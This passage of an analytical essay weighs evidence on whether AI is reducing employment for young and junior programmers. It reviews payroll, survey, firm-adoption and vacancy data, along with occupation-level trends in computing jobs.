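The reply is that education may be part of how AI affects jobs. If AI mostly replaces knowledge that people learn from textbooks, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest, it will do the most harm in occupations with many graduates. Controlling for education would then remove some of AI's real effect from the estimate. Education and exposure to AI are also hard to separate, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed fifth of occupations.

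The estimate that accounts for education is too imprecise to settle the question. For companies in the data since 2018, the gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 20 points. But exposed workers up to the age of 30 also fell behind less exposed ones in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, so trouble among graduates can't fully explain the gap.

#### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explains why companies hire a smaller share of juniors in jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as the payroll data allowed and found that AI exposure, not remote work, predicted the decline.

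The difference may come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and classified people as junior by their position, while the payroll study used age. A 40-year-old who retrains as a programmer could therefore count as junior in Lambert and Schindler's study but not in the payroll study. Neither result is strong enough to justify dismissing the other.

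#### Weaker results elsewhere

The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, and the difference could be due to chance. The gap in the payroll data over the same period was 13.2 points.

The survey and the payroll data disagree mostly in education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many programmers work, the gap is 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data. The payroll results are therefore more believable for programmers than for the whole economy. But ADP's clients tend to be large companies, and the study leaves out start-ups founded after 2021, which might be hiring some of the juniors missing from the payroll data.

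The gap also shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare young workers within the same company, which removes the effect of the company growing or shrinking. The gap is then about 7% for the most exposed fifth of occupations and 11% for the next fifth. When they apply the stricter rules from their first version to the new data, the 7% gap falls to about 5% and is no longer statistically significant.

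Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) don't claim to know whether AI caused the divergence. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, they write that they "cannot yet answer that question definitively". They think AI may be playing a meaningful role, mainly because the gap has kept growing and is concentrated among young workers in jobs where people use AI for automation. That seems reasonable, but the study can't show how much of the 19% is due to AI.

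### Companies that adopted AI

Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't gives better evidence of cause than comparing occupations. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's study of American résumés and job advertisements. Junior employment fell sharply at companies that adopted AI, relative to those that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. The fall was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI, and employers increasingly dropped tasks that AI can do from their advertisements for junior jobs.

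That last detail is helpful because high interest rates might make a company hire fewer juniors but wouldn't obviously change which tasks it wants them to do. It also fits Raymond and Dillon's finding that Copilot reduced technical hiring at large firms.

In Denmark, however, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, but it was no larger at companies that encouraged staff to use AI. If AI caused the decline, it should have been larger at companies that adopted it. Encouragement is a rough measure of adoption, since a company can recommend chatbots to its staff without changing whom it hires. Still, the result suggests that companies, including those that adopt AI, might be hiring fewer juniors for some other reason.

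Chen and Stratton did not detect a change in total staff, but this is consistent with either result because juniors are a small part of most companies.

Some evidence suggests that AI has increased employment. Johnston and Makridis found that employment in America grew more in sectors with greater exposure to AI. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because a sector that adds five senior jobs for every two junior ones it cuts will grow even as beginners find it harder to get hired. Johnston and Makridis's data also end in 2024, before coding agents spread.

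Other researchers find little effect on total employment. The Budget Lab at Yale, for example, finds hardly any relationship between AI exposure and employment in the government's monthly survey. Tucker, of the US Census Bureau, found that hiring of young people in exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT came out. A drop that early is hard to attribute to AI, because few companies had reorganised their work around it, and some of the decline may have begun before ChatGPT's release.

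### Which programming jobs are growing

The number of software developers in the United States rose about 10%, from 1.53 million in May 2022 to 1.69 million in May 2025, according to official figures cited in *AI has torched the market for junior programmers*. Growth slowed to 2% in the final year, and employment trends in other computing jobs were very different.

| Occupation | Change in employment, May 2024 to May 2025 |
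| --- | --- |
| Data scientists | +12% |
| Systems analysts | +4.4% |
| Software developers | +2% |
| Software testers | −6.5% |
| Web developers | −11% |
| Computer programmers | −16% |

In these statistics, a "computer programmer" mainly writes code to someone else's specification, while a software developer also helps decide what to build. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern if AI is taking over writing code but not deciding what to build. Part of the change could also come from employers giving the same people new job titles.

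Demand for developers has picked up since then. Software vacancies on the job site Indeed reached a low in May 2025 and then rose for thirteen months in a row. By October 2026, job listings were up 15%, with senior and AI-related roles leading the recovery, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026).

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job* that vacancies for beginner developers fell 27% in four years, while senior developers' pay jumped. The figures come from the Burning Glass Institute, a research group, and Girls Who Code, a charity. The comparison starts near the peak of the 2022 hiring boom, so the fall looks larger than it would against a normal year.

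Vacancies are also an imperfect guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs, but with less intention of filling them. If so, a 15% rise in listings may mean a smaller rise in hiring.

Large companies have made opposite decisions about hiring junior programmers. The same blog post reports that IBM is tripling its entry-level hiring, because it thinks juniors with AI can do work that used to require seniors, and that Salesforce hired no engineers in its last financial year.

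### Prospects for computer science graduates

*AI has torched the market for junior programmers* reports a 6.1% unemployment rate among computer science graduates, higher than among liberal arts graduates. If this puts students off computer science, a fall in the number of young developers in 2030 could mean that fewer people had trained for the job, rather than that companies didn't want them.

If fewer students chose computer science, those who did graduate would face less competition, and starting pay could rise if companies then wanted more juniors than universities were producing. But students have to guess what the market will be like when they finish. Someone who avoids computer science in 2026 because of that year's job market would normally have started work in 2030.

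### What this means for the three views

Experienced developers have done about as well as the optimists predicted. Most developers use AI, and the number of developers over 30 has grown. But the optimists' account leaves out graduates who would have used AI at work but never got a programming job.

The fall in junior hiring is the best evidence so far that AI will replace skilled workers, though other causes probably contributed. People who hold the strongest version of this view also expect senior workers to lose out, but that hasn't happened.

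The divide also differs from the one people usually describe when they worry about uneven adoption, because it comes from differences in experience rather than in access to AI or skill with it. A new graduate may use coding agents as well as anyone on the team she wants to join, so a subscription or a training course wouldn't solve her problem. She lacks the experience employers now ask for, which she would normally have gained in the job she can't get.
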